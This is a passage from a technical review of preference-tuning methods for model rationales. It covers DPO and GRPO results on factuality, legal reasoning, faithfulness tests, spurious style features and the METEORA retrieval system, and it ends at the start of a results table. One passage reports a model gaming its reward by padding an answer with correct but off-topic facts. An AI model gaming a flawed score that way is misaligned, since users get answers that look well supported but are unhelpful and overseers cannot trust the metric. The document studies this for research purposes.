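Open-ended answers rarely have a single correct version to check against. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) wanted to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions at length. They checked its answers with VeriScore, which splits each answer into separate claims and compares them with web search results. The model wrote ten responses to each of about 4,000 questions, and the researchers paired two that differed as much as possible in precision, the share of claims that the search results supported.

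The two responses in each pair had to differ in precision by more than 0.1, so that the preference was clear, and the chosen response's length had to be within 10% of the rejected one's. Without the length condition, the chosen responses would tend to be shorter, since leaving out a doubtful claim raises precision, and DPO would train the model to write short answers. About 3,700 pairs remained.

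Chen and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several new answers to each question during training, scores them and makes the above-average ones more likely. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untuned model's.

| Training | Basis for labels or reward | Precision, % | Supported claims per answer | Win rate, % |
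|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Precision | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | Precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DPO nearly matched GRPO on precision, but its answers became less helpful. The headline comparison, 37.8% for DPO against 54.4% for GRPO, probably greatly overstates the advantage of online training, because the better GRPO run also rewarded relevance. When both methods were trained only for precision, the gap was about 6 points. Adding relevance to the reward contributed the other 11, so the labelling rule seems to have mattered more here than the training method.

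*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that DPO cannot explore beyond its fixed pairs to find better responses. No labelling rule can change this. Online training with GRPO can explore, but it can also find new ways to exploit a flawed score. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded the number of supported claims as well as precision. Both measures rose, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

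Search rationales could have a similar problem. If the label depended only on the share of retrieved chunks that were relevant, a rationale that retrieved a single, obviously relevant chunk would get full marks, even if the clause needed to answer the question was in another chunk.

### Letting a stronger model diagnose the errors

A stronger model can read the rationale itself. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) to answer yes-or-no questions about legal documents and explain their answers. The small model first attempts the questions. A stronger model then diagnoses its mistakes and turns each into a general instruction for repeating it, such as to ignore the time frame when calculating a limitation period. The instruction names no particular document, so the researchers can apply it to many. The stronger model writes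 a rejected rationale by following the instruction, then writes a corrected version as the chosen one.

Many of these pairs would be too easy to be useful. Li and colleagues therefore ask the small model whether each rationale is correct, and compute

difficulty = P("correct" | rejected rationale) − P("correct" | chosen rationale)

The probabilities are normalised so that "correct" and "incorrect" add up to 1. If the small model gives the flawed rationale 0.7 and the sound one 0.4, the difficulty is the difference, 0.3. Training uses only pairs whose difficulty is above a threshold. The small model first learns from the chosen rationales by supervised fine-tuning, then trains with DPO. Adding DPO gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning alone in every setting tested.

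On Contracts QA, a public set of questions about contract clauses, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 87% to 93% with an open Qwen model as the teacher and to 97% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself scored 92%. Li and colleagues also had another model check every rationale for errors, which allows a rare estimate of how often a right answer comes with faulty reasoning. With the Qwen teacher, 93% of answers were right but only 83% of rationales passed, so at least 10% of answers were right but had a rationale that failed. On Sara Entailment, a harder test of statutory reasoning, the figures were 73% and 42%, so at least 31% of answers were right but had a failed rationale. These gaps are large enough to matter, although some of the failures may be the checking model's own errors.

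A competent teacher would probably reject the fees rationale, because its mistake is visible in the text. But this method replaces evidence from the search with the teacher's judgements. If the teacher had wrongly learned that caps appear only under a "Limitation of Liability" heading, it could mark down rationales that point elsewhere and train the generator to make the same mistake.

Text written by a stronger model can also be harder to learn from. When Lai and colleagues used steps corrected by GPT-4 as the chosen outputs, Qwen2-7B gained 0.3 points on MATH, compared with 1.0 when it learned from its own steps. They explain that the model gives a low probability to text it didn't write, which makes that text hard to reinforce. LegalDrill's supervised stage may reduce this problem by making the teacher's rationales more probable before DPO starts, but Li and colleagues report no comparison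 with pairs written by the student.

They found that 1,000 to 2,000 examples were typically enough. Much smaller sets look risky. *POVQA* (Dahal, Ghimire and colleagues, 2026) used 239 questions about 12 films, with a human-written answer and rationale for each question. Its model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, took a compressed version of the film as input and wrote a rationale followed by an answer. Training began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO on pairs that labelled a rationale and its answer together as preferred or not. Such a label cannot show which part earned the preference.

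Supervised fine-tuning raised the best F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, from 0.212 to 0.550. After DPO the best score was 0.543, and measures of how closely the rationales matched the human ones rose or fell by less than 0.01. These were single runs, so differences this small could easily be noise, and Dahal and colleagues warn that DPO can be unstable with few pairs. On new material, 5,000 questions about television programmes from the TVQA dataset, the tuned model scored 64.7% and the untuned model 69.7%. That drop reflects the whole training procedure, not DPO alone.

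### Whether the rationale drives the answer

None of these rules measures whether the model used its rationale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, a useful one helps the reader reach a goal, and a faithful one reflects how the model reached its decision.

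Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, tested faithfulness by swapping the reasoning. One question asks whether the Greek god Poseidon is similar to the Roman god Vulcan, and the right answer is no. The researchers keep the question but replace the reasoning with a text about Neptune, who is similar to Poseidon. If the model relies on its reasoning, its answer should change. The indirect effect is the resulting fall in accuracy:

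indirect effect = accuracy with the original reasoning − accuracy with the swapped reasoning

When reasoning steps were altered, GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time. The low rate suggests unfaithfulness, though error correction may explain part of it. On mathematics problems, GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as wrong and still reached the right answer.

Paul and colleagues then trained two models. The first learns by DPO to write rationales, with correct rationales as chosen outputs and counterfactual or irrelevant ones as rejected. The second answers after reading the rationale, and the reward for causal effect applies to it. It learns to give the right answer after a correct rationale and the corresponding wrong answer after a counterfactual one. A further term widens the gap between how strongly it favours the right answer after a correct rationale and after a counterfactual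 one.

With models of 770 million parameters, the pair scored about 5 points higher than supervised fine-tuning with rationales on each of four question sets. Leaving out DPO lowered scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points, while leaving out the training on counterfactual answers lowered them by 1.3 to 4.1. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from teaching the second model to use rationales rather than from improving them. Paul and colleagues also read 100 rationales on each of two question sets. They judged 77% and 59% of the DPO model's rationales to be relevant, compared with 74% and 54% after supervised fine-tuning. Differences this small could be due to chance.

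A reader trained this way learns to follow a rationale even to a wrong answer, so it loses some of the resistance that GPT-4 showed to altered mathematics. Anyone who could influence the rationale would gain more control over the answer.

DPO can also target faithfulness directly. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several rationales for each question and scored them with a faithfulness test. They used the highest-scoring rationale as the chosen output and the lowest-scoring as the rejected output, whether or not the answer was right. Some tests alter the rationale, for example by inserting a mistake or cutting it short, and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Another test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether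 the answer changes.

Across three models of four to eight billion parameters, DPO raised faithfulness scores by an average of 0.020 and supervised fine-tuning by 0.013, both small gains on scales that run up to 1. Gains on one test did not always carry over to another. Training for sensitivity to inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model scores well on that test by keeping its answer when the wording changes. Sun and colleagues stress that no gold standard exists for faithfulness, so a higher score may mean only that the model has learned to pass one test.

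Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose by an average of 6.3 points with DPO and 7.8 with supervised fine-tuning. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it barely changed. A model's reasoning can therefore become more faithful while its answers improve. However, the experiment does not show that training for better answers makes reasoning more faithful, and a rule that checks only answers does not directly reward a model for using the reasoning it writes.

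A search rationale drives the selector directly, so the fees rationale would easily pass a swapping test. If the insurance rationale replaced it, the search would no longer find the clause. The fees rationale did cause the right result, but through a misunderstanding that happened to match this contract. To catch the misunderstanding, developers would have to read the rationale or try the same instruction on contracts that word the cap differently.

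## What a preference-tuned rationale generator learns to repeat

A learned pattern is something a trained generator repeats across inputs. In a search rationale, it can be in the wording, the structure (the opening, the use of lists, the length) or the search strategy. METEORA's rationales for the liability question may contain examples of all three, but we cannot tell from one question which of them the generator repeats elsewhere.

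| Kind | Example | Useful if | Accidental if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "shall not exceed" | Lawyers commonly write caps this way | One law firm drafted all the training contracts |
| Structure | A list of phrases to search for | The encoder matches lists to clauses better than it matches full sentences | The chosen rationales happened to contain more lists |
| Search strategy | Look in the indemnification section | Caps usually appear there | The training contracts share a template that puts them there |

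The selector works from an embedding of the rationale's text, so different wording or length can change which chunks it picks, even if the strategy stays the same.

An apparent mannerism, such as a habitual opening word, can improve a model's results. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, rather than DPO or search, to train a single vector on mathematics problems, which they added to a model's internal state at one layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the untrained model and a fully trained one, mainly by making the model more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Perhaps a solution that begins with "To" is more likely to set out a method. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct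 the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

### Why training does not separate useful patterns from accidental ones

DPO receives two texts and a label, with no record of why one text did better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses the consequences in a simplified model that scores a text by adding up weighted features. Core features *c* determine which text is preferable. Spurious features *s* merely accompany the preferred text in the training data. With weights *a* and *b*, the model's log-probabilities for the two texts differ by

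log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x*) = *a* · [*c*(*y*⁺) − *c*(*y*⁻)] + *b* · [*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻)]

Training can lower the loss by increasing either product. At the first step, each weight moves in proportion to the average difference in its feature between chosen and rejected texts. Suppose that only the chosen rationale names the right section in 60 of 100 pairs, and only the rejected one does in 10, so the average difference is 0.5. If only the chosen rationale contains a list in 40 pairs, and only the rejected one does in 20, the difference for lists is 0.2. The first step then increases the weight on lists by two fifths as much as the weight on naming the right section, even if lists do nothing for the search. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a second route, by which a spurious feature that is equally common in chosen and rejected texts can still acquire a weight through its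 correlation with a core feature.

More data of the same kind need not solve the problem. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, modelled annotators who favour some attribute of a text regardless of quality. Annotator *k* has a bias θₖ, and *g*(*y*) is 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it does not:

P(*k* prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) + θₖ · [*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)])

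If we add a number *d* to the reward of every text with the attribute and subtract *d* from every annotator's bias, all the probabilities stay the same. We can therefore use comparisons to tell that one annotator is more biased than another, but no number of comparisons can tell us how much of a shared preference is bias and how much is quality. If the model learns *d* as reward, its odds of writing a text with the attribute rather than the same text without it are multiplied by e^(*d*/β), so even a modest shared bias has a large effect when β is small.

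To measure how annotators' biases affect a model trained with DPO, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to the answers in UltraFeedback, a public set of chat preferences. The first names in the signatures suggested a gender and a race, and 60 simulated annotators favoured some signatures over others. If two answers were equally good, an annotator with the average bias would pick the one with the favoured signature about 73% of the time. The model began with no preference between signatures, but after DPO it gave the favoured one a probability of 0.96. DPO on preferences from 227 real people had a similar effect, making the model favour longer answers and Markdown formatting.

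The researchers' own method, BA-DPO, estimates the bias separately and keeps most of it out of the model. It removed 81 to 95% of the shift in signatures and about half of the lengthening. But developers have to name the attribute in advance. When the researchers named only one of two planted attributes, the other remained. This is a serious limitation for rationales, because an accidental search habit may go unnoticed.

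METEORA's labels come from an automatic check rather than annotators, but such a check can also be consistently biased. Suppose its encoder matches long rationales to clauses more easily than short ones. Long rationales would then win more comparisons, and the generator would learn to write them. This habit would be useful with that encoder, but it would persist without any benefit if the developers later switched to an encoder that lacked the bias.

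One remedy is tie training, which *Style-Debiased DPO* describes as adding pairs that match in content but differ in style, with the winner picked at random. Training on these pairs favours neither style. For search rationales, developers could rewrite a successful rationale in another style, check that it still leads to the clause, and add both versions as a tie. They could not treat every pair of successful rationales as a tie. The ceiling and fees rationales both led to the liability clause, but only one was based on a correct reading of the question.

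### Length, format, jargon and flattery

Most measurements of accidental patterns concern chat. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they prepared 100 questions and collected three human judgements on each pair of answers. They then compared the majority human judgement with those of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

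Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The details differ a good deal by feature. Models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Flattery was mainly a weakness of the judges. They preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, against about 50% for people. (Some judges also fall for openings with no content at all.)

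The training pairs seem to be part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data behind all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it just 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models favoured jargon much more strongly than people did. A small imbalance in the data may therefore produce a strong preference in the model, although this correlation cannot rule out other causes.

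Their retraining experiment is better evidence that the preference pairs control these habits. After they added pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, because the reward models had not favoured those features more than people did and the new pairs overcorrected them.

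These features would have a different value in a search rationale, so the chat results don't establish that they are faults there. Flattery has no obvious use in search. Jargon might help, because "aggregate liability" is probably closer to contract language than "the most they can owe". Vagueness might help or hurt, because a vague rationale is slightly similar to many clauses but not especially similar to the right one.

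What DPO teaches also depends on which models wrote the pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied DPO when one fixed model writes all the chosen texts and another writes all the rejected ones. In pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families, the model could easily tell chosen from rejected texts by length alone. In a pair of Olmo 2 models with similar output lengths, formatting such as bold type and hash marks accounted for most of the structural difference between their outputs. The paper attributes DPO's unstable training and poorer results to such shortcuts, but acknowledges that it did not test this by altering the features directly. The risk should be smaller when one model writes both texts, as in the mathematics experiments of Pang and colleagues, although correct and incorrect texts from a single model can still differ in length or format.

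### Particular words or their meaning

A generator trained on rationales that mention a "cap" might learn to look for limits on liability, or it might only learn to write "cap". Razin and colleagues' work on implicit reward models is the closest evidence on which is more likely. For each of six language models of one to eight billion parameters, they trained two reward models on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The explicit one computes a score from the model's internal representation of the whole text, while the implicit one uses DPO's implicit reward as the score.

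They trained the models on chat preferences from UltraFeedback and, in a separate experiment, on mathematics solutions. After the chat training, they tested the models on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on two new subjects, mathematics and code. After the mathematics training, they used a different set of mathematics answers to test changes in wording, and chat and code as the new subjects. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six models and three training runs of each; guessing would score 50%.

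| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Unseen pairs of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Unseen pairs of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After mathematics training, rewording the answers reduced the implicit models from near-perfect accuracy to little better than guessing, while the explicit models were unaffected. The chat result is less clear than usually summarised. The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit models on reworded answers, but they were also less accurate before the rewording, which lowered their accuracy by only 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models. Razin and colleagues reply, in effect, that unseen chat answers already differ in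 wording from the training answers, so the first row also partly tests rewording.

The result for new subjects supports the opposite conclusion and deserves as much weight. After chat training, the implicit models beat the explicit ones by almost 10 points on mathematics and code. After mathematics training, the two performed about equally, but only because both were close to guessing. The researchers leave the cause of the implicit models' advantage to future work, but the implicit reward must have captured something more general than the words of the chat answers.

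Their theory explains the weakness with wording. In the simplest case, every output is one word and the model's internal representations stay fixed. An update raises the chosen word's score, lowers the rejected word's and leaves all others unchanged. Suppose a generator gives "cap" a probability of 0.5, "limit" 0.4 and "fee" 0.1, and an update prefers "cap" to "fee", changing their scores by +1 and −1. The new probabilities are about 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02. "Limit" has lost nearly half its probability, although it means much the same as "cap" and no preference pair marked it as worse.

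Training an implicit reward model doesn't change the relative scores of two words that never occur in the training data. In this simple case, Razin and colleagues prove that the model ranks such pairs no better than chance, however long it trains. An explicit model can do better because its score depends on the representation, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Longer texts and full training are more complicated, but the implicit model still depends on matching tokens.

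In a small experiment, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, which means they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement. With only eight answers to learn from, the exact words were unusually good cues, so a larger and more varied set of rationales would probably produce a milder effect.

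Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as rank them. They proved that a model can rank answers accurately without being able to write good ones. In the route-finding task described earlier, for example, the implicit model never wrote a correct route but ranked unseen pairs slightly more accurately than the explicit model, which scored 98.0%. Further tests ruled out two other explanations, the use of representations partway through a text and the subtraction of the reference model's log-probability.

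These results suggest that DPO could teach a rationale generator to favour particular phrases, such as "shall not exceed", over equally good ones. The one-word example concerns the probability of writing a word, so it applies to generation as well as ranking, whereas the accuracy figures apply only to ranking. Those figures also do not show whether a generator trained on contracts would keep its search habits when asked about privacy policies, since the implicit models performed well on a new subject in one experiment and badly in the other.

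### A push along one direction

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO mostly pushes a model's internal state in one direction, much the same for every prompt, and leaves its knowledge in place. If so, a generator would learn a general style more readily than a set of separate search skills.

The argument starts from the token vectors described earlier. With **h**(*x*) for the model's internal state after prompt *x* and **e** for a token's vector, the token's log-probability is **h**(*x*) · **e** minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's removes that term:

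log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x*) = **h**(*x*) · (**e**⁺ − **e**⁻)

Moving **h**(*x*) along **e**⁺ − **e**⁻ is therefore the quickest way for it to favour the chosen token. This direction depends only on the two tokens, not on the prompt.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set out where this stops being exact. The identity holds for one choice between two tokens after the same text. For two full rationales, it holds at the first token where they differ. From then on the model is continuing two different texts, so the internal states differ and the normalising terms no longer cancel. Different pairs also contain different tokens and so give different directions. And DPO changes the model's parameters, which move the internal state only indirectly. The claim that all this adds up to one shared push,

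**h** after DPO ≈ **h** before DPO + α**d**, with the same **d** for every prompt,

is an approximation that needs evidence of its own.

Raina and colleagues used DPO to train a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on chat preferences, then measured how this had shifted its final internal state on each held-out prompt. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift, so they were nearly parallel. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the tuned model's states, it behaved almost like the original model. Adding the same direction to the original model's states produced much of the tuned behaviour, but adding too much made replies drift from the question.

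These results support a large common component, though the conditions were probably favourable. The experiments used a beta of 1, which keeps a model much closer to its reference than the usual DPO values of around 0.1, and this sort of approximation works best for small changes. Chat preferences also reward similar qualities on every prompt, whereas pairs of search rationales might reward "shall not exceed" for one question and "visible to" for another. The paper also tends to treat the average measured shift and the difference between two token vectors as interchangeable, but they can differ.

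*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) built a direction from the internal activations on about 100 preference pairs and added it to an untuned model, which then matched or beat models tuned with DPO. This shows that one direction can be enough for general chat preferences, but DPO may not find the same one.

Some habits fit a single direction better than others. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train small additions to a model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. The effect of these additions can vary with the context. For 150 concepts, the researchers compared the average shift the additions produced with a fixed direction computed by a standard method. The two agreed better for broad changes, such as a switch of language or output format, than for context-dependent changes, such as the framing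 of an argument. Where agreement was low, a different fixed direction might still fit better.

For rationales, this suggests that a single change, the same for every question, could produce a fixed opening or a list format, while directing liability questions to the indemnification section and privacy questions elsewhere would require changes that depend on the question. If so, among the learned patterns, structure should vary least across questions and search strategy should vary most.

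Related models may share some of these directions. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for one model, this time at every layer, and inserted them into other models of the same family. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Between other versions the share was often about a third, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse. Someone with a model closely related to a generator might therefore learn something about the generator's habits, but how much they would learn can't be reliably judged from how similar the models' names are.

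### Testing a rationale generator directly

None of these experiments trained a model to write search rationales. They measured ranking, general chat, mathematics or the control of style, so applying them to METEORA's generator is an inference. Saxena and colleagues did test METEORA without DPO, but a comparison of the system's results cannot identify which habits the training added. A direct test would need no attacker and could use existing question-and-answer datasets:

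1. Train several generators from the same starting model: some with DPO on the real labels, some with DPO on shuffled labels, and some with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen rationales.
2. Ask each generator, and the untuned model, for rationales on unseen questions. Include the original questions, paraphrases of them, and questions on a new subject such as privacy policies.
3. Count recurring phrases, openings, lists and lengths automatically. Have readers who do not know which model wrote a rationale record where it tells the system to search.
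4. Rewrite the rationales to remove one pattern at a time, then run the selector again on the same documents.

The shuffled labels would show which habits come from the training procedure itself. The paraphrases and the new subject correspond to the two kinds of change in Razin and colleagues' tests. A generator that recommended "shall not exceed" when asked who can see a user's posts would be repeating the phrase outside the questions where it helps. The last step would separate useful patterns from accidental ones, at least for that selector and those documents. If the right clause drops out of the results when a phrase is removed, the phrase was helping the selector find it.

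The researchers could also plant a harmless opening in some rationales so that, in pairs where only one rationale has it, that rationale wins, say, 55%, 65% or 80% of the time, and then measure how often the tuned generator uses it. This would show whether small imbalances grow in rationale training as they seem to in chat. About 390 independent questions per generator would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a habit's rise from 50% to 60% of rationales at the usual 5% significance level. Training several generators of each type would matter more than adding questions, because a habit seen in only one run might come from chance and not from the labels.

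## METEORA, a retrieval system built on tuned rationales

METEORA, which Saxena and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses search rationales to choose which retrieved chunks to keep. These rationales replace the re-ranker that many RAG systems use to score chunks against the question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, serves as the rationale generator, verifier and answering model, but only the generator needs DPO.

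METEORA's generator writes its rationales without seeing the document, and an encoder then finds chunks that resemble them. A user can trace which rationale a chunk matched, but the system never writes a reason for choosing that particular chunk. The conference's summary for general readers gets this order wrong when it describes METEORA as judging each retrieved piece of evidence and asking why it is useful.

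### From expert annotations to preference pairs

METEORA labels rationales automatically, but the labelling depends on a lot of earlier expert work. Its preference pairs come from datasets in which experts had marked the passages that answer each question. According to the system's project page, *Ranking-free evidence selection for sensitive-domain RAG* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026), legal professionals annotated the commercial contracts, corporate attorneys annotated the merger agreements, and scientists annotated the research papers.

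Each preference pair needs one rationale that leads to the marked passage and one that misses it, so a question whose rationales all succeed or all fail yields no pair. Unless the researchers sampled more rationales for such questions, training would have concentrated on questions of medium difficulty.

A theoretical appendix describes a different procedure. A model writes one rationale explaining why a relevant chunk is relevant, and another trying to justify an irrelevant chunk. The first rationale, together with its chunk, is preferred to the second. The label depends on which chunk the rationale was written for, with no check on whether the rationale would find that chunk. The implementation details and the project page both describe labelling by search result, so the researchers probably did that.

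In one of the paper's successful examples, the generator was asked which law governs the marketing agreement from the liability example, and it wrote two rationales. The first pointed to clauses on dispute resolution or choice of law. The second suggested checking the sections on "Assignment/Change of Control" for mentions of governing law, which is an odd place to look. The system found the right clause, which names Nevada, and answered correctly. Because the second rationale contains the words "governing law", its embedding may well lie close to that clause regardless of which section it names. If so, the labelling rule would reward the bad advice along with the useful words.

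Saxena and colleagues trained the model on a small scale, using a beta of 0.05, going through the training pairs three times and updating the model after every two pairs. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They saved the model after each pass and kept the version that gave the chosen rationales in the validation data the highest implicit reward.

Picking a version this way offers some protection against likelihood displacement, because it favours a model that has made the chosen rationales more probable. But with only three saved versions to compare, even the best may have made the chosen rationales less probable than they were at the start. The measure also ignores the rejected rationales, so a version that made both kinds more probable could be selected.

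### What the generator no longer sees

During training, the generator receives the question *x* and the correct evidence *e*. In use, it receives only the question, because the system has not yet found the evidence. DPO therefore adjusts π(*y* | *x*, *e*), but the system relies on π(*y* | *x*). The same parameters produce both distributions, so training on one affects the other, but the loss does not specify by how much.

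Suppose that 60% of contracts express a liability cap with "shall not exceed", 25% with "limited to" and 15% with "capped at". A generator that can see the clause can name the right phrase every time. Without the clause, naming only the most common phrase is right 60% of the time, listing the top two covers 85% of contracts, and listing all three covers every contract. The rationale in the liability example lists exactly these three phrases, as a good general habit would produce, although the untuned model might have written the same list.

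After training, the generator no longer sees the evidence and has to rely on general habits. Two features of the data make this easier. The commercial contracts come from CUAD, whose annotations cover 41 categories of clause. Its 4,042 questions average about 99 per category, so a generator trained on four fifths of them would see each category about 79 times in different contracts. The research papers come from QASPER, in which people wrote questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract, while the answers are deep in the text. A generator can do well there by learning where papers usually put each kind of information.

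Saxena and colleagues explain the benefit of DPO in much this way. They say the tuned generator turns "How does this model work?" into a search for methodology sections, experimental protocols and evaluation metrics, and that this behaviour carries over to legal documents. They also say it recognises that "liability limitation", "damages exclusion" and "loss indemnification" refer to the same concept. A lawyer would disagree, because a limit on what a company owes differs from a promise to cover someone else's losses. Grouping the terms can still help a search, since contracts often put such clauses close together, but an answer that treated them as equivalent would be wrong.

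During training, the generator is given the evidence clause, so it can do well by repeating the clause's wording. If it kept that habit when given only the question, it would have to invent the wording, and the selector would search for a sentence that may not exist. The validation score might not reveal this problem, because the validation data presumably included the evidence too. A better test would compare how much evidence the whole system finds with and without DPO when the generator is given only the question.

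The researchers recognise two related risks in an appendix. The generator may write convincing but false rationales that justify irrelevant chunks, so they suggest checking factual consistency during training and penalising fabricated rationales. Questions or documents in real use may also differ from the training data, so they suggest more varied data and continued training. These are untested proposals for future versions of METEORA.

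Some of the generator's regularity comes from its prompt rather than from DPO. The prompt specifies concise rationales that each represent a different search strategy, written as a short description in square brackets followed by a sentence. It also includes an example in which a question about the limitations of a paper's approach is answered with ten rationales. The first is to look for sections titled "Limitations" or "Threats to Validity". An untuned model given this prompt would already write fairly predictable rationales.

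### From rationales to chunks

The selector embeds the rationales and chunks with an encoder called Sentence-BERT, then builds its selection in three steps.

First, it pairs each rationale with the chunk whose embedding is most similar. Each rationale therefore selects a chunk, even if the others match different ones. Four rationales select four chunks, or fewer if some match the same one.

Second, it averages the rationale embeddings into a pooled embedding and compares that with every chunk in the document. Averaging favours chunks that partly match several rationales. For example, two rationales with embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3) have an average of (3.5, 0.5). A chunk at (3, 4) matches the first rationale perfectly but has a similarity of only 0.71 to the average. A chunk at (7, 1) has a similarity of 0.71 to each rationale but matches the average perfectly. The first step makes up for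 this by guaranteeing a place for each rationale's best match.

The pooled comparison produces a list of similarities sorted from highest to lowest, and the selector has to decide where to stop. Instead of a fixed *k*, it looks for an elbow, a point where the similarities suddenly drop. Suppose that the six highest similarities are 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58, and that the document has no other chunks. The drops from each to the next are

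0.02, 0.01, 0.18, 0.01, 0.02

Their mean is 0.048 and their standard deviation is about 0.066. The z-score of a drop is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

*z* = (drop − mean) / standard deviation

The third drop has a z-score of (0.18 − 0.048) / 0.066, or about 2.0. The other drops are all below the mean, so their z-scores are negative. The selector therefore cuts the list after the third chunk and keeps the chunks with similarities of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79.

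The largest z-score that *n* numbers can produce is √(*n* − 1), which is 2 for five drops and more than 10 for the 109 drops in a contract of 110 chunks. A z-score of 2.0 is therefore harder to reach in a short document than in a long one. The rule also stops at the first unusually large drop, even if a larger one comes later, so one chunk that matches the rationales far better than the rest could end the list early.

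If the similarities fall too evenly for any drop to stand out, the selector subtracts each drop from the one after it to find where the list bends most sharply, and cuts there. In the example, the differences are −0.01, 0.17, −0.17 and 0.01. The bend lies around the third drop, but whether the cut falls after the second or the third chunk depends on how the code numbers the positions. This could affect whether a relevant chunk reaches the answering model.

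Third, the selector adds the chunks next to those it has already picked, because a clause may be split between two chunks. The final selection combines the matches to individual rationales, the chunks above the cutoff and these neighbours.

Saxena and colleagues report that the selector missed the liability clause. This means the clause's chunk was not the closest match to any of the three rationales, fell below the cutoff in the pooled list, and was not next to a selected chunk.

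### The verifier

The selected chunks then go to the verifier, which checks them one at a time. Its prompt contains the question, the rationales, summaries of the chunks it has already checked and the current chunk. The verifier can flag a chunk for a factual error, for contradicting an earlier chunk or for what the researchers call an instruction violation.

Under its prompt, the verifier should flag clear factual errors only when it is more than 90% confident, and should assume that a chunk is valid unless there is strong evidence against it. This protects genuine evidence but also gives false text the benefit of the doubt. The order of checking may matter too. The verifier has nothing to compare the first chunk with, so if that chunk is false, its summary becomes part of the record against which the verifier judges the true ones.

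The rationales appear in this prompt under the heading "Flagging Instructions". The same rationales therefore guide both what the selector looks for and what the verifier rejects, so the two may share a weakness.

### Results on clean documents

Saxena and colleagues measured recall, the share of the marked evidence that the system selected, and precision, the share of the selected chunks that contained marked evidence. They compared METEORA with six conventional re-rankers and two based on large language models. For each dataset, every competitor received as many chunks per question as METEORA selected on average. ContractNLI consists of non-disclosure agreements, PrivacyQA of privacy policies, FinQA of financial reports and MAUD of merger agreements.

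| Dataset | Average chunks selected | Best re-ranker, recall | METEORA without DPO, recall | METEORA, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
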